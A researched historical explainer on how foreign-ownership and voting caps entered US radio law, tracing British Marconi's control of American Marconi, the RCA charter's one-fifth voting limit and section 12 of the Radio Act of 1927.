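# Foreign-ownership caps on US radio companies, from the RCA charter to the Communications Act

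## British Marconi and American wireless before 1919

A foreign-ownership cap is a fixed limit on the share of a company's stock or votes that foreigners may hold. Caps in US radio date from 1919, when the founders of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) wrote one into the company's charter. Congress put similar limits into the Radio Act of 1927 and then into section 310 of the Communications Act of 1934, which is still in force. Governments now face a related question about foreign money in the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and a cap is one option. The radio caps grew out of a dispute over one firm, the Marconi Wireless Telegraph Company of America (American Marconi), and its British parent.

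### What wireless was for

Wireless telegraphy sent the dots and dashes of the telegraph through the air instead of along a wire. Guglielmo Marconi tested it for the British army and navy in 1896 and 1897. He described its range under oath in *Testimony of Guglielmo Marconi, recalled*, part of the U.S. Senate's 1912 inquiry into the loss of the Titanic. A good coastal station could reach a well-equipped ship 400 or 500 miles away by day and often more than 1,000 miles away at night. The record was about 6,000 miles, from Ireland to Argentina, but some messages sent over that distance were lost.

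When Congress passed its first general radio law in 1912, practical radio consisted almost entirely of communication between ships and with the shore, according to Davis (1927) in *The Law of Radio Communication*. Congress had created part of this demand with a 1910 act that required ocean passenger steamers with fifty or more people aboard to carry a set with a range of at least 100 miles (Lewis, 1931, *Radio Laws of the United States*). American Marconi leased sets to such ships. Its president, John W. Griggs, a former governor of New Jersey, told Congress in 1917 that the ship-to-shore business brought in "a trifling profit", according to the company's staff paper, *Marconi Service News* (1917).

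Traffic between continents was potentially more valuable. Griggs described American Marconi's plans for it in an October 1919 circular to stockholders, printed in Wireless Age's *A New and Powerful Wireless Company* (1919). Before the war, the company had nearly finished two stations in New Jersey for messages to Britain. It had others in California and Hawaii for messages to Japan, and was building a pair in Massachusetts for messages to Norway.

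Undersea cables already carried international messages, and Britain dominated the cables. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963), a retired naval captain's account that takes the Navy's side throughout, describes how Britain had used its cables and merchant fleet together to expand the empire's trade. During the First World War, Britain cut the cables between Germany and the United States, so Americans had to use radio to exchange business messages, diplomatic messages and news with Berlin. An enemy could cut a cable, but Marconi told the senators that another station could only copy a radio message, not stop it.

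The US Navy needed radio to reach its Atlantic, Pacific and Asiatic fleets and feared that submarines would cut the remaining cables, its radio officer Stanford Hooper wrote in the magazine *Radio Broadcast* in 1922. Radio also offered a way to avoid relying on Britain's cables. But the strongest radio company in the United States had a British parent that worked closely with the British government. In 1912 the parent, Marconi's London company, held a contract, still awaiting Parliament's approval, to build long-distance stations for Britain in Cyprus, Egypt, India, South Africa and Singapore, in return for a tenth of their receipts for up to 28 years. Zajácz, in *Liberating American Communications*, argues from archival research that the ownership rules in early American radio law were part of the Navy's strategy to break Britain's supremacy in international communications.

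*Wireless Telegraphy*, a US government report of 1904, describes how the Marconi Company, which ran stations near Nantucket for a New York newspaper, refused messages from ships that used other makers' equipment. The company lost its place on the government's light-ships as a result. Congress later dealt with such refusals in the 1912 law, which required shore stations open to the public to exchange messages with any similar station or ship, whatever system it used. The requirement applied to both American-owned and foreign-owned stations.

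### How a company is owned and steered

A company divides its ownership into shares, which together make up its capital stock. Each share normally carries one vote. Shareholders elect directors, who appoint officers to run the business day to day. A company that controls another, usually by holding most of its voting stock, is the parent, and the company it controls is a subsidiary.

Control is the power to decide what a company does. Marconi gave the senators an example in an earlier session, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Testimony of Guglielmo Marconi, cont*. He explained that the ships' wireless operators worked for a subsidiary, but "this company is controlled by the company of which I am the chairman". A senator asked whether he had enough influence to carry out the committee's wishes, and he said yes. The committee accepted his promise as chairman of the parent company, though he did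 not employ the operators and needed no contract with them.

Under ordinary majority voting, a holder with more than half the votes can choose the whole board. A much smaller holding is often enough, because many small shareholders never vote. Someone with 18% of the shares wins any ballot in which less than 36% are voted, even if every other voter is opposed. A percentage of shares is therefore only a rough guide to control, since the same percentage can give far more power in a company with thousands of scattered investors than in one where a single other person holds the rest.

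American Marconi shows most of the ways one company can steer another. It was a New Jersey company, formed in 1899 according to Scripoworld's *Marconi Wireless Telegraph Company of America*, a collectors' page on its old share certificates. Griggs and the other senior officers whom Marconi identified to the Senate worked in New York. But the British company had always held what Griggs called a substantial stock interest, and the two companies shared directors. Marconi was a director and vice-president of the American company, and Godfrey Isaacs, who managed the British company, also sat on the American board. A shared director helps decide matters on which the two companies' interests may conflict, such as how to split the revenue from a transatlantic message.

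The British company's patents also gave it control over American Marconi, which was licensed to use them only in the United States and Cuba. American Marconi could send a message from New Jersey, but it had no right under those patents to build the receiving station in Britain or Brazil. From the start, the plan was for the British company to handle the other end under a contract called a traffic agreement. A limit on foreign shareholding does not address this kind of control, because American Marconi would have remained dependent on the British company even if Americans had bought every share. Howeth notes that RCA itself signed a traffic agreement with British Marconi before the end of 1919.

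Counting foreign shareholders requires distinguishing the owner of record, who is named as shareholder in the company's books, from the beneficial owner, who enjoys or directs the shares. The two differ when a bank, a broker or a friend acting as nominee holds shares for somebody else. A later radio case shows how this can hide an owner. According to a court opinion reprinted by the broadcasters' trade association (NAB, 1946), the regulator refused to renew the licence of the station WOKO because the company had concealed that a family named Pickard were the beneficial owners of 240 shares, which it had issued to one of them "or his nominee". The Pickards' nationality was not at issue, but an alien could use the same arrangement.

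### The citizenship rule of 1912

The Radio Act of 1912 required a federal licence for nearly all radio transmission that crossed a state or national border. Section 2 limited licences to US and Puerto Rican citizens and to companies formed under federal law or the law of a state, a territory or Puerto Rico (U.S. Congress, 1912).

An individual's eligibility for a licence depended on citizenship, while a company's depended on where it was incorporated, meaning the place under whose law it was created. An alien, the statutes' word for a person who is not a US citizen, could not hold a licence, even after decades of living in New York. The same alien could form a New Jersey company, keep all the shares, appoint the whole board, and apply in the company's name. A company formed in London was ineligible even if Americans owned all of it. American Marconi qualified because it was a New Jersey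 company.

Officials noticed the gap within weeks, when a company organised in New York applied for a licence to send transatlantic telegraph messages from Sayville, on Long Island. As Davis recounts, the Secretary of Commerce and Labor had reason to believe that German capital controlled the company, and Germany did not let American-owned companies do the same there. The Secretary asked the Attorney General whether this was a ground for refusal. In October 1912 the Attorney General answered that it was not, because Congress had specified who could have a licence and the Secretary had no discretion to turn away an applicant who qualified.

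The reasoning rested partly on a House committee report, which had compared the licences to the papers the government issued to about 25,000 merchant ships and described the system as a way of listing stations. The courts later took the same view. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc*, Van Orsdel (1923) wrote for a federal appeals court that the government had to issue a licence to an eligible applicant. The dispute concerned interference between stations, not foreigners, but the court adopted the Attorney General's opinion from the Sayville case and quoted it at length.

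Congress required each licence to specify "the ownership and location of the station", but in practice the owner was the company that applied. A 1925 licence reprinted in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (Wilkerson, 1926) names Zenith Radio Corporation as the owner and describes it as incorporated in Illinois. An official who wanted to know whether Zenith itself had foreign owners would have had to look elsewhere.

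It is unclear how far Congress meant to leave American radio companies open to foreign ownership. Davis presents the law as a measure for safety at sea, written when transoceanic radio was almost unknown, and on that view few members had reason to think about shareholders. The law did provide for war by requiring every licence to let the President close or take over the station in an emergency, with compensation for the owner. But it had no test of whether a company registered in the United States was American in any other respect. Zajácz's *Reluctant Power* traces doubt about this question through American policy of the period and links it to the multinational company, then a new corporate form.

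### The Shipping Board's affidavits

By 1919 American Marconi was losing business because of its British shareholding. The United States Shipping Board, the federal agency in charge of the government's merchant fleet, awarded it a contract to maintain the wireless sets on some of the Board's ships, on condition that it supply affidavits that American citizens owned a majority of its shares. Griggs told the stockholders that the company could not supply them. Howeth, relying on testimony from 1923, places the demand during the war. Griggs, writing much closer to the event in October 1919, called the award recent.

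Griggs was asking his stockholders to approve a sale of the business to RCA, so he had a motive to describe the company's position as hopeless. But the affidavits are the most concrete part of his case, and according to both accounts, the company failed to produce them.

Why it failed is less clear. The British company's own block, which General Electric bought in September 1919, was 364,826 of roughly two million shares, less than a fifth and too few by itself to put Americans in the minority. Yet Hooper wrote in Radio Broadcast that the American directors knew most of the stock was in British hands. Both can be true if other British investors held much of the rest. Another possibility is that the company could not tell how much of its stock was foreign-owned, because its books listed owners of record and nobody could safely swear to the citizenship of beneficial owners whose names were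 not in them. Griggs gave no figure for the total foreign holding. In 1916, when officials circulated a draft law with a limit on alien shareholding, Edward Nally, the company's general manager, passed over that clause because, by Howeth's account, he did not want to reveal the percentage.

The Board's test, unlike the Radio Act's, depended on who owned a company's shares, with the threshold at half, and not on where the company was incorporated. But the test was a condition in one agency's contract and bound only companies that wanted the work, so American Marconi could fail it and remain a lawful licensee.

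### The Navy's bills and the alternator

The Navy wanted to go further and take commercial radio out of private hands. Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels backed a bill that would have let naval stations carry commercial messages, and he urged Congress to buy the existing private stations. The bill would also have limited alien shareholding and banned alien officers. It stalled in committee in early 1917 as the country moved towards war. Daniels tried again after the armistice, but the committee unanimously shelved the bill in January 1919. Most of his officers then turned to another plan, a strong private company under American control.

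General Electric, the American electrical manufacturer, owned the Alexanderson alternator, a large rotating machine that produced a continuous radio wave powerful enough for dependable service across an ocean. British Marconi wanted exclusive use of it. According to Howeth, the company offered just over $3 million for 24 complete transmitters and then another $1 million towards development costs, but General Electric insisted on royalties. Exclusive use would have given the Marconi companies the best long-distance transmitter of the day, in addition to their existing patents and stations.

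Franklin D. Roosevelt, then acting Secretary of the Navy, wrote to General Electric on 4 April 1919 and asked it to confer with the department before reaching any final agreement. Three days later Hooper and Admiral William Bullard, the Navy's director of communications, met the company's representatives in New York to persuade them not to make the sale. Bullard argued that it would secure a British monopoly of world communications, and he told Owen Young of General Electric that President Wilson was interested in the matter. The directors replied that they had a duty to recover their stockholders' money and that no American radio company could afford the machines, but they gave way and voted to end the talks on the sale.

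The Navy objected to American Marconi's ownership more than to its managers' conduct. Later that month Hooper told Nally that the company's American directors were blameless, but that foreign control of the country's international communications had to end. General Electric had spent over $1 million on a transmitter and now had no buyer for it. Within days of the vote, Young was in Washington to ask the Navy what to do with the transmitter, and the two sides began planning the company that became RCA.

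## The RCA charter of 1919: limits on shares, votes and directors

General Electric and the Navy first planned to found the new company on a contract with the government, and they had a draft by the end of May 1919. As Howeth describes it, the Navy would urge Congress to give the company an American monopoly of low-frequency radio, then used for transoceanic communication, and a senior naval officer would sit in on board meetings. When Secretary Daniels returned from Europe, he objected to the monopoly and delayed signing while he tried again for government ownership. General Electric went ahead without him. The limits on foreigners were therefore set out in a private document, the charter that RCA obtained under Delaware company law on 17 October 1919.

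*The Continuous Wave* (Aitken 1985), a history that draws on Owen Young's papers, traces the 20% figure to a plan of 19 June 1919, four months before the charter. The plan, an amended version of a proposal by Edward Nally of American Marconi, reserved the votes on 80% of the new company's stock for American citizens and let shareholders of any nationality vote the other 20%. Nally had a practical reason to leave foreigners some votes. The merger needed the approval of American Marconi's shareholders, many of whom lived abroad and would have been hard to persuade if the plan had taken away all their votes.

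### The three clauses

Jome's *Economics of the Radio Industry* (1925) quotes two clauses of the charter. One required every director and officer of RCA to be a US citizen "at the time of such election". The other allowed the board to issue special share certificates, for up to 20% of the shares outstanding, which foreigners could own and vote "without restriction". According to *What It Is* (1954), RCA's question-and-answer booklet for the public, a further clause let the company give the US government a part in running it, "by contract or otherwise", as far as the board thought advisable.

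Later writers give different versions of the share clause. Howeth says that no more than 20% of the stock could be "held and voted" by foreigners. Archer (1938), in *History of Radio to 1926*, says the limit applied to what aliens might hold "as voting stock". RCA's own booklet says American citizens had to hold at least 80% of the shares and does not mention votes. *RCA Corporation*, a dealer's page about an old share certificate, mentions only an American majority.

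If foreigners had owned 30% of RCA and could vote half of those shares, the company would have satisfied Howeth's, Archer's and the dealer's versions of the rule but broken the booklet's. Jome's text does not fully settle the matter, because it covers only the special certificates and leaves open what a foreigner could do with an ordinary one. Its phrase "without restriction" implies that some restriction applied to ordinary certificates. The best evidence of that restriction is the October 1919 circular in Wireless Age, in which American Marconi's president, John Griggs, wrote of issuing a limited number of shares "which can be voted if held by foreigners". That wording, like the June plan, suggests that foreigners could own other RCA shares but could not vote them. On this reading, the charter limited foreign votes but not foreign ownership. The booklet's version looks like a loose paraphrase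 from a time when the difference no longer mattered to RCA.

Under a limit of this kind, foreigners can cast more than 20% of the votes. For example, Americans might own 50 of a company's 100 shares and foreigners the other 50, with special certificates for 20 of the foreign shares and no vote for the remaining 30. If every eligible holder votes, foreigners cast 20 of the 70 votes, or about 29%.

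The clause also limited foreign holdings by number of shares, regardless of their price. RCA had preferred stock, which received a fixed 7% dividend first, and common stock, which received what was left. Each share of either kind carried one vote. According to Jome's figures, at the end of 1922 the 3,955,974 preferred shares had a book value of $5 each and the 5,734,000 common shares about $2.38 each. Foreigners holding the full 20% would therefore have had about 14% of the company's book capital if all their shares were common, or 29% if all were preferred. A holder's equity interest, meaning their share of a company's capital and profits, can thus be well above or below their share of the votes.

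### How foreign share certificates worked

The charter let the board decide whether to issue foreign share certificates. If it did, it had to include the new shares in the total when it calculated the 20% limit, which continued to apply to all outstanding foreign certificates. Each certificate had the words "foreign certificate" on its face, and its holder had the same rights as any other shareholder.

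Most of RCA's first foreign shareholders were to come from American Marconi, whose investors would receive one preferred and one common share of RCA for each old share. Griggs told the stockholders he hoped, but did not promise, that General Electric would help find enough foreign share certificates for "all or substantially all" of the foreigners among them.

If a New Yorker later sold ordinary shares to a Londoner, the buyer could vote them only by exchanging them for foreign certificates, and only if the 20% limit had not been reached. If a Londoner sold foreign certificates to a New Yorker, the shares would still count toward the limit until the new owner exchanged them for ordinary ones. A foreign share certificate could therefore be worth more to a foreigner than an ordinary one, although both paid the same dividend.

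RCA had to enforce these limits itself. The clauses that Jome prints give no government office a role in the count. The company's agents recorded each change of ownership, and its officers would have had to decide at a meeting whether the holder of an ordinary certificate was an American. A shareholder who disagreed could have sued. Under the 1912 Act, the Secretary of Commerce could not have refused RCA a station licence over a wrong decision.

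The obvious way around the rule was to use an American nominee, such as a bank that voted ordinary shares on the instructions of a client in London. A foreign investor could also have formed an American company to hold the shares. The clause in Jome's book does not define "foreigners", so it is unclear whether the term would have covered a New Jersey company with only British shareholders.

### The block that General Electric bought

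British Marconi's holding in American Marconi would have fitted under the new cap. The 364,826 shares that General Electric bought from British Marconi in September 1919 were 18.2% of American Marconi's two million shares. That total follows from a 1919 newspaper report, reprinted by Archer, that put the company's capital at $10 million in $5 shares. It also matches the figures of General Electric's comptroller, who went over the company's books that July and valued it at $12 million, or $6 a share.

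Other foreigners owned a good deal more. In June 1919 Nally told General Electric's negotiators that American Marconi had 28,000 shareholders and that over half the stock was abroad. He did not know exactly how much of it belonged to British Marconi. London brokers held large amounts, probably on British Marconi's behalf, and Nally guessed that its managing director, Godfrey Isaacs, would end up with about a quarter of American Marconi. This helps explain why the company could not give the Shipping Board affidavits of majority American ownership. Nally's estimate is better evidence than Archer's account. Archer calls the company "largely an American-owned corporation" and writes as if the 364,826 shares were all that the British had. Nally was speaking privately to a buyer who was about to inspect the books, and he had no reason to exaggerate a fact that embarrassed his company.

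His figure also allows a rough test of the cap. RCA planned to issue 2,135,174 shares to General Electric and up to four million to American Marconi's shareholders, for a total of up to 6,135,174. The table is based on the assumption that foreigners owned exactly half of American Marconi, slightly less than Nally said, and received two RCA shares for each old share.

| Case | RCA shares going to foreigners | Share of all RCA stock |
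|---|---|---|
| British Marconi's block alone, if it had not sold | 729,652 | 11.9% |
| All foreign holders, if British Marconi had not sold | 2,000,000 | 32.6% |
| All foreign holders after British Marconi sold | 1,270,348 | 20.7% |
| Most that foreign share certificates could cover | 1,227,034 | 20.0% |

Only the purchase made it possible for RCA to give votes to nearly all its foreign shareholders within the 20% limit, which may be why Griggs wrote "substantially all". The close fit could be a coincidence, because the limit was in the June plan before anyone knew how many shares Isaacs would sell.

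Isaacs saw that a cap on foreign ownership would still let British Marconi hold some shares. At the London negotiations in August, he asked why it should not keep two or three million dollars' worth of stock in the new company, adding that it had already promised the US government not to vote its American Marconi shares. At $5 a share, $3 million would have bought 600,000 preferred shares, just under 10% of RCA and well inside the limit. Two days later he dropped the idea and asked for a higher price. Aitken thought the proposal had no chance, because Washington insisted that the new company be completely free of British influence. General Electric's New York office expected the whole transaction, including rights outside the United States, to cost about $3 million.

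The American side thus applied a much stricter standard to British Marconi than it wrote into the charter. The charter let thousands of scattered foreign investors keep their votes, up to a total of 20%. It set no separate limit for a single foreign holder and no special rule for a competitor or a company close to a foreign government. General Electric bought out the one foreign shareholder that worried the Navy.

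British Marconi held 18% of American Marconi, too little for a majority at a shareholders' meeting. Howeth calls the block "the controlling shares", but Aitken points out that General Electric could not carry a vote with it and needed proxies from other shareholders overseas. Isaacs could help deliver those proxies, which gave British Marconi influence beyond its own votes, in addition to its board seats and patents. Hooper complained in Radio Broadcast about the "practical ownership and direction" of the stations by people who were not US citizens, and a promise not to vote the shares did not resolve that complaint.

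### Americans on the board

The citizenship clause kept Isaacs and Marconi off RCA's board but allowed Americans who had worked with them. In November 1919 the shareholders elected eight directors, four from General Electric and four from American Marconi, including Griggs. Nally became president; he was born in Philadelphia, so the clause did not bar him. Some Navy officials opposed him because he had managed a Marconi company for six years and they feared that British influence would continue through him. Archer writes that the fears proved groundless.

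A large American shareholder, General Electric, kept the old British connection in check. If General Electric exchanged its American Marconi shares on the same terms as everyone else, it began with about 47% of RCA's votes. By 1922 it had about 26% and Westinghouse, another electrical manufacturer, had about 21%. Foreigners with a combined 20% could not have outvoted the two companies if the companies acted together.

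That protection did not last, because General Electric and Westinghouse gave up their shares after an antitrust settlement in 1932. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the radio regulator from 1934, examined RCA in its *Report on Chain Broadcasting* (1941). By then RCA had nearly 250,000 stockholders, none with as much as 0.5% of the stock, and the FCC concluded that the company's managers in effect chose their own successors. A foreigner who acquired 20% of the stock would have had at least forty times as many shares as anyone else.

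No foreigner came near that position. According to RCA's booklet, the company had about 177,000 stockholders in 1954, and no stockholder of record had as much as 4% of the votes. Foreigners held less than 5% of the stock, which was less than a quarter of the limit. The booklet does not explain how RCA identified its foreign holders, and a count from the company's books would have missed anyone who used an American nominee. Federal law by then also set a one-fifth limit for companies with radio licences, so the low figure cannot show what the charter would have achieved alone.

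### The government's seat

On 3 January 1920 Nally wrote to President Wilson and invited him to send a representative to RCA's meetings. The company had added a by-law under which it "may permit" such a person to present the government's views to the board. Nally's letter explained the timing. A Senate subcommittee was considering a bill, drafted by Navy experts, to keep foreign companies and aliens out of the radio business. Some of its restrictions would not apply to a company whose by-laws let a naval officer of at least captain's rank attend and speak at its meetings, and RCA was preparing to qualify for that exemption.

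The Navy nominated Admiral Bullard, and Wilson approved him on 14 January. Bullard was to "present and discuss informally" the government's views on radio. He had no vote or veto, whereas a modern golden share lets a government block certain company decisions. He could, however, learn of RCA's plans early and argue the government's case before the directors acted. In its letter to Wilson, the Navy said it wanted this access because its transoceanic stations and RCA's raised shared technical problems, which it wanted to settle before anyone spent money. It also stated the government's interest in keeping control of RCA in American hands.

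Howeth reports that Bullard attended 29 of the 32 meetings between 14 January 1920 and 28 July 1931. The end date must be wrong, since Howeth says in the same chapter that Bullard had died by 1929. The correct year is probably 1921, because 32 meetings in a year and a half is more believable for a new company than fewer than three a year for eleven years.

At RCA's board meetings, Bullard could report the Navy's opinion, but he could not commit the State or Commerce departments, or Congress. By Howeth's account, Young, who had sat through meetings with Bullard as chairman of the board, stated before the end of 1921 that he knew of no executive department that could speak with authority on radio.

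### Agreements with foreign companies

While the charter limited foreign shareholders, RCA was making the long-term agreements with foreign companies that it needed for overseas traffic. On 22 August 1919, Young cabled his negotiators terms that covered patents as well as traffic. RCA would have the exclusive use of General Electric's and British Marconi's radio patents in US territory, and British Marconi would have the same right in the British Empire, with a special arrangement for Canada. Elsewhere, with some exceptions, each company could use the other's patents and compete. British Marconi would send all its radio traffic for the United States through RCA, and RCA would send all traffic for Marconi territory through Marconi stations.

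British Marconi could also buy the alternators. In July, Young and his colleague Albert Davis told Bullard that they would probably sell some to British Marconi. Bullard replied that he hoped the company would not sell them "all over the world", and asked for a traffic agreement as part of any deal. Once an American company was set to own the US stations, he no longer treated a sale as the threat he had seen in April.

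RCA made a similar bargain with the French. In September 1919 Nally had already signed an agreement to take over a high-power station at Tuckerton, New Jersey, from the Compagnie Générale de Télégraphie sans Fil. The agreement included an exclusive 25-year licence to the French company's patents, and Aitken judges that it guaranteed freedom from French competition in the United States indefinitely.

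None of this counted towards the 20%, since it involved no RCA shares. Under these contracts, RCA also gave up the use of the patents in most of the British Empire. Aitken nevertheless sees a real change from American Marconi, because British Marconi and RCA would now deal with each other "as equals, not as parent and subsidiary". British Marconi needed the relationship too, since RCA had the alternator and the backing of General Electric's laboratories.

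RCA and British Marconi argued openly about control of the joint company they formed in South America in 1920. Each was to provide half the capital, but RCA was to name five of the seven directors. British Marconi soon objected, and by the end of the year the two had settled on a board of nine, five from RCA and four from British Marconi. RCA kept its majority, and Americans would still manage the stations.

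French and German companies were also planning stations in South America, and RCA's directors thought there was too little business for all of them. In Paris on 14 October 1921, RCA, British Marconi, the Compagnie Générale and the German company Gesellschaft für drahtlose Telegraphie agreed to pool their South American concessions for overseas radio, and the use of their patents there, under nine trustees until 1945. Each company appointed two trustees. RCA also nominated the chairman, who had to be an American "of high standing" with no connection to RCA.

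The chairman voted only to break a tie, but could also cancel a decision as a substantial injustice to the minority if a company's two trustees were outvoted and appealed. Jome calls this an American veto and reports that people called it a "Monroe Doctrine in Radio", after the US policy of keeping European powers out of the Americas. The comparison overstates American control, because three European companies were part of the arrangement and held six of the nine votes. They could outvote RCA, which would then have to persuade an independent chairman that they had treated it unjustly. The chairman could not impose a policy that RCA wanted, and a European company could use the same appeal against RCA.

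The trustees had to control at least 60% of the votes in each national company that ran the stations. The president of each company had to be a citizen of the country where it was incorporated. This rule secured little for Brazil and Argentina, because foreigners controlled the votes. Young proposed a similar trusteeship for China, but the Navy was lukewarm and the plan was never carried out.

### What a private charter can bind

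A charter binds the company, its directors and its shareholders. If RCA's board had issued foreign share certificates for 25% of the stock, a shareholder could have asked a Delaware court to stop it. But shareholders can change a charter, usually after the board proposes an amendment. RCA's shareholders changed its share structure in April 1936, when they adopted a plan to retire one class of preferred stock and exchange another for new shares, according to the Film Daily Year Book's *Radio Corporation of America*. A merger could also have removed the limits, because the merged company could have a new charter without them. In the 1930s Delaware law allowed a merger if the holders of two-thirds of the shares in each company agreed.

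Foreigners with 20% of the votes could not have removed the cap by themselves, but the American shareholders could have, and they might have wanted to if a foreign buyer had offered them a high enough price. The charter gave the government no way to stop them. Bullard had no vote, and RCA had made its promise about American control to Daniels during negotiations, not in a contract that the Navy could enforce.

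The founders wrote one enforceable protection into a contract, against a takeover by the US government. If the government took over RCA other than in a war or national emergency, the property that American Marconi had transferred to RCA would go back to American Marconi. Most of RCA's patent agreements with other companies had a similar term. Daniels was still asking Congress for public ownership of radio, and under these terms a takeover would have left the government with a company without much of what made it valuable.

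In 1919 RCA had good reasons to keep its word anyway. The government held the high-power stations until the end of February 1920, the Navy was an important customer, and Congress was considering laws against foreign control. These pressures came from outside the charter and could weaken while the company continued to operate. They also did not stop foreigners from owning RCA's competitors outright, which the 1912 Act still allowed.

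## The Radio Act of 1927: a voting cap as a condition of a licence

Congress applied limits like RCA's to every licensee through the *United States Radio Act of 1927*, which President Coolidge approved on 23 February that year. Section 12 barred aliens, foreign governments and foreign companies from holding a radio station licence. It also barred any American company that had an alien officer or director, or in which aliens could vote more than one-fifth of the stock.

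### From the Navy's bills to section 12

The federal limit on alien shareholding began in the officials' draft law of November 1916. Joshua Alexander, who chaired the House committee on merchant shipping, introduced the draft almost unchanged as H.R. 19350. In "Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly", a chapter of his naval history, Howeth (1963) reports "spirited debate" over the limit and over a ban on alien officers, but does not give the percentage. The debate took place at hearings in January 1917, published in the House Committee on Merchant Marine and Fisheries' 447-page *Radio communications* (1917).

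At that time the limit was a secondary safeguard, since it mattered only for whatever business stayed private after the purchases Daniels wanted. It became more important once the plan for government ownership had failed. The Navy's next attempt, the Senate bill of January 1920, exempted companies from some of its restrictions if they admitted a naval officer to their board meetings, but Section 12 has no such exemption.

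How the clauses passed from the 1920 bill into the Act is less clear. The House Committee on Merchant Marine and Fisheries' *Radio communication. To regulate radio communication* (1924) records four days of hearings on a later bill, and committees of both houses held more in early 1926. The House passed the bill that became the Act, H.R. 9971, by 218 votes to 123 on 15 March 1926. According to the Congressional Record (1926), members asked for a separate vote on only one amendment, a proposal to punish slander by radio, which they rejected. They did not vote separately on the alien clauses that day, although they may have argued about them earlier.

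By then most of Congress's attention was on broadcasting. Davis, the Commerce Department's solicitor, writes that the Attorney General advised in July 1926 that the department could not refuse licences or assign wavelengths. New stations opened, others changed wavelength at will, and listeners complained of the interference. In December Coolidge asked Congress for a law to end the "chaos". The alien clauses therefore became law in an act that Congress passed mainly to deal with interference.

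### Where the one-fifth came from

The evidence that Congress took the figure from RCA is circumstantial. The charter and section 12 both limit the shares that foreigners can vote, not the shares they own, to the same fraction of the company's whole stock. Both also require the directors and officers to be citizens, and the Navy had a part in the origins of each.

Congress also had a practical reason to choose one-fifth. RCA handled much of the country's overseas radio traffic and had given votes to foreign shareholders in the 1919 merger. A one-fifth cap let RCA qualify for licences without changing its charter, but a one-tenth cap might have forced it to cancel some of those votes.

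RCA's limit could also have come from the proposed legislation. Edward Nally, whose proposal was the basis of the June 1919 plan for RCA's shares, had spoken for American Marconi at the November 1916 meeting on the draft law. He had therefore seen a proposed federal limit on alien stock before he helped design RCA's. If the 1916 draft also set the limit at one-fifth, the charter and the Act may both have taken the figure from it. Neither Howeth's account of the early bills nor Davis's chapter on the Act quotes anyone explaining the number, so it is plausible but not established that Congress copied RCA.

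### Who could not hold a licence

Clause (a) of section 12 barred "any alien or the representative of any alien". It made no exception for permanent residents or for stations of no military importance, so a Canadian who had taught school in Detroit for thirty years could not get a licence for a hobby set. Of the 18,057 private stations that Davis counts at the start of 1927, 14,768 belonged to amateurs. The bar on alien amateurs lasted for decades, and in December 1970 a House subcommittee was considering a bill to let permanent residents hold amateur licences (House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce, *Alien Amateur Radio Operators*, 1970).

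Naturalisation removed the bar completely. In 1985 the Australian newspaper owner Rupert Murdoch wanted to buy a group of American television stations. He became a US citizen, and the sale went through after an FCC hearing, according to *FCC Restrictions on Foreign Ownership*. His businesses and connections abroad did not disqualify him, because the clause depended on citizenship alone.

The ban on a "representative" of an alien blocked the simplest way around the rule, which was to have an American apply for the licence and take instructions from abroad. The Act did not define "representative", so its scope was unclear. A lawyer who holds a licence for a client in London is clearly a representative, but an American owner who has borrowed heavily from a London bank may not be.

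Clause (b) barred foreign governments and their representatives, and no official could waive it. When the State Department wanted to let foreign governments run transmitters in the United States, it had to ask Congress to change the law. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Foreign Radio Stations* (1962) records the hearing on that request. Clause (c) kept the 1912 Act's bar on companies formed under foreign law.

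Clause (d) made an American company ineligible if even one officer or director was an alien. The charter required RCA's directors to be citizens when they were elected, so a director who later gave up US citizenship could have served out the term. The Act applied to a company of which any director "is an alien", so the same director would have prevented RCA from getting its next licence.

The ban on alien directors also applied to organisations without shareholders. Davis lists 94 schools and colleges and 43 churches among the owners of the principal broadcasting stations in 1926. A church corporation was ineligible for a licence if its board included an Irish priest who had never become a US citizen.

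The Act was less strict about the people who worked the equipment. Anyone who operated a transmitter needed an operator's licence, but Congress set no citizenship test and left the qualifications to the Secretary of Commerce. A company with a Canadian treasurer was ineligible for a station licence, but it could employ a Canadian telegraphist unless the Secretary's rules barred aliens from the job.

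### What "may be voted" covers

The last part of clause (d) barred a company if "more than one-fifth of the capital stock may be voted by aliens", their representatives, foreign governments or foreign companies. The regulator had to add these holders' shares together, so ten aliens with 3% each would disqualify a company even if they had no connection to one another.

The word "may" refers to the right to vote, so shares count even if the alien who holds that right never uses it. They also count if an American owns them but has given a foreign bank the right to vote them. They probably do not count if an alien receives the dividends but an American trustee votes the shares independently, although a regulator could argue that the trustee is the alien's representative.

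Non-voting shares do not count towards the alien total. Suppose a company has 100 shares, of which 40 carry one vote each and 60 carry none. In the table, "capital stock" is assumed to mean all 100 shares.

| Shares that aliens hold | Part of the stock they own | Part of the stock they may vote | Part of the votes they have | Can the company hold a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 non-voting | 60% | 0% | 0% | Yes |
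| 20 voting | 20% | 20% | 50% | Yes |
| 60 non-voting and 20 voting | 80% | 20% | 50% | Yes |
| 21 voting | 21% | 21% | 52.5% | No |

In the third case, the company is still eligible even though aliens own four-fifths of it and have half its votes. If a company had 100 voting shares and 400 non-voting ones, aliens could hold every vote without exceeding one-fifth of the stock. Aliens would then choose all the directors, who would have to be US citizens.

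A regulator could avoid this result by counting only voting shares as capital stock. Aliens could then hold at most 8 of the 40 voting shares in the company in the table. That reading suits a rule meant to keep control in American hands, but Congress wrote "capital stock", not "voting stock". The two readings gave the same result for a company whose shares all had one vote each, as RCA's did in 1922.

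American Marconi, as it stood in 1919, would have failed the new test on both its directors and its foreign votes. But if Marconi and Isaacs had left the board and the smaller foreign shareholders had sold to Americans, the company could have held a radio licence with British Marconi still its largest shareholder, voting its full 18.2% block. British Marconi could also have kept its patent licence and traffic agreement with the company, because section 12 did not cover contracts.

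The clause also did not cover stock that foreigners held through an American company. If Londoners owned a New Jersey company that owned a licensee, the votes in the licensee belonged to an American company. Congress did not address this until 1934.

### Refusal, transfer and revocation

The Act granted the use of radio channels "but not the ownership thereof", for a limited time and on conditions. Several earlier bills had included this idea, among them one the Senate passed in 1924 that called the ether, the supposed medium of radio waves, the "inalienable possession" of the American people and their government. Because station owners had only temporary permission to use a channel, Congress could decide who was eligible for it.

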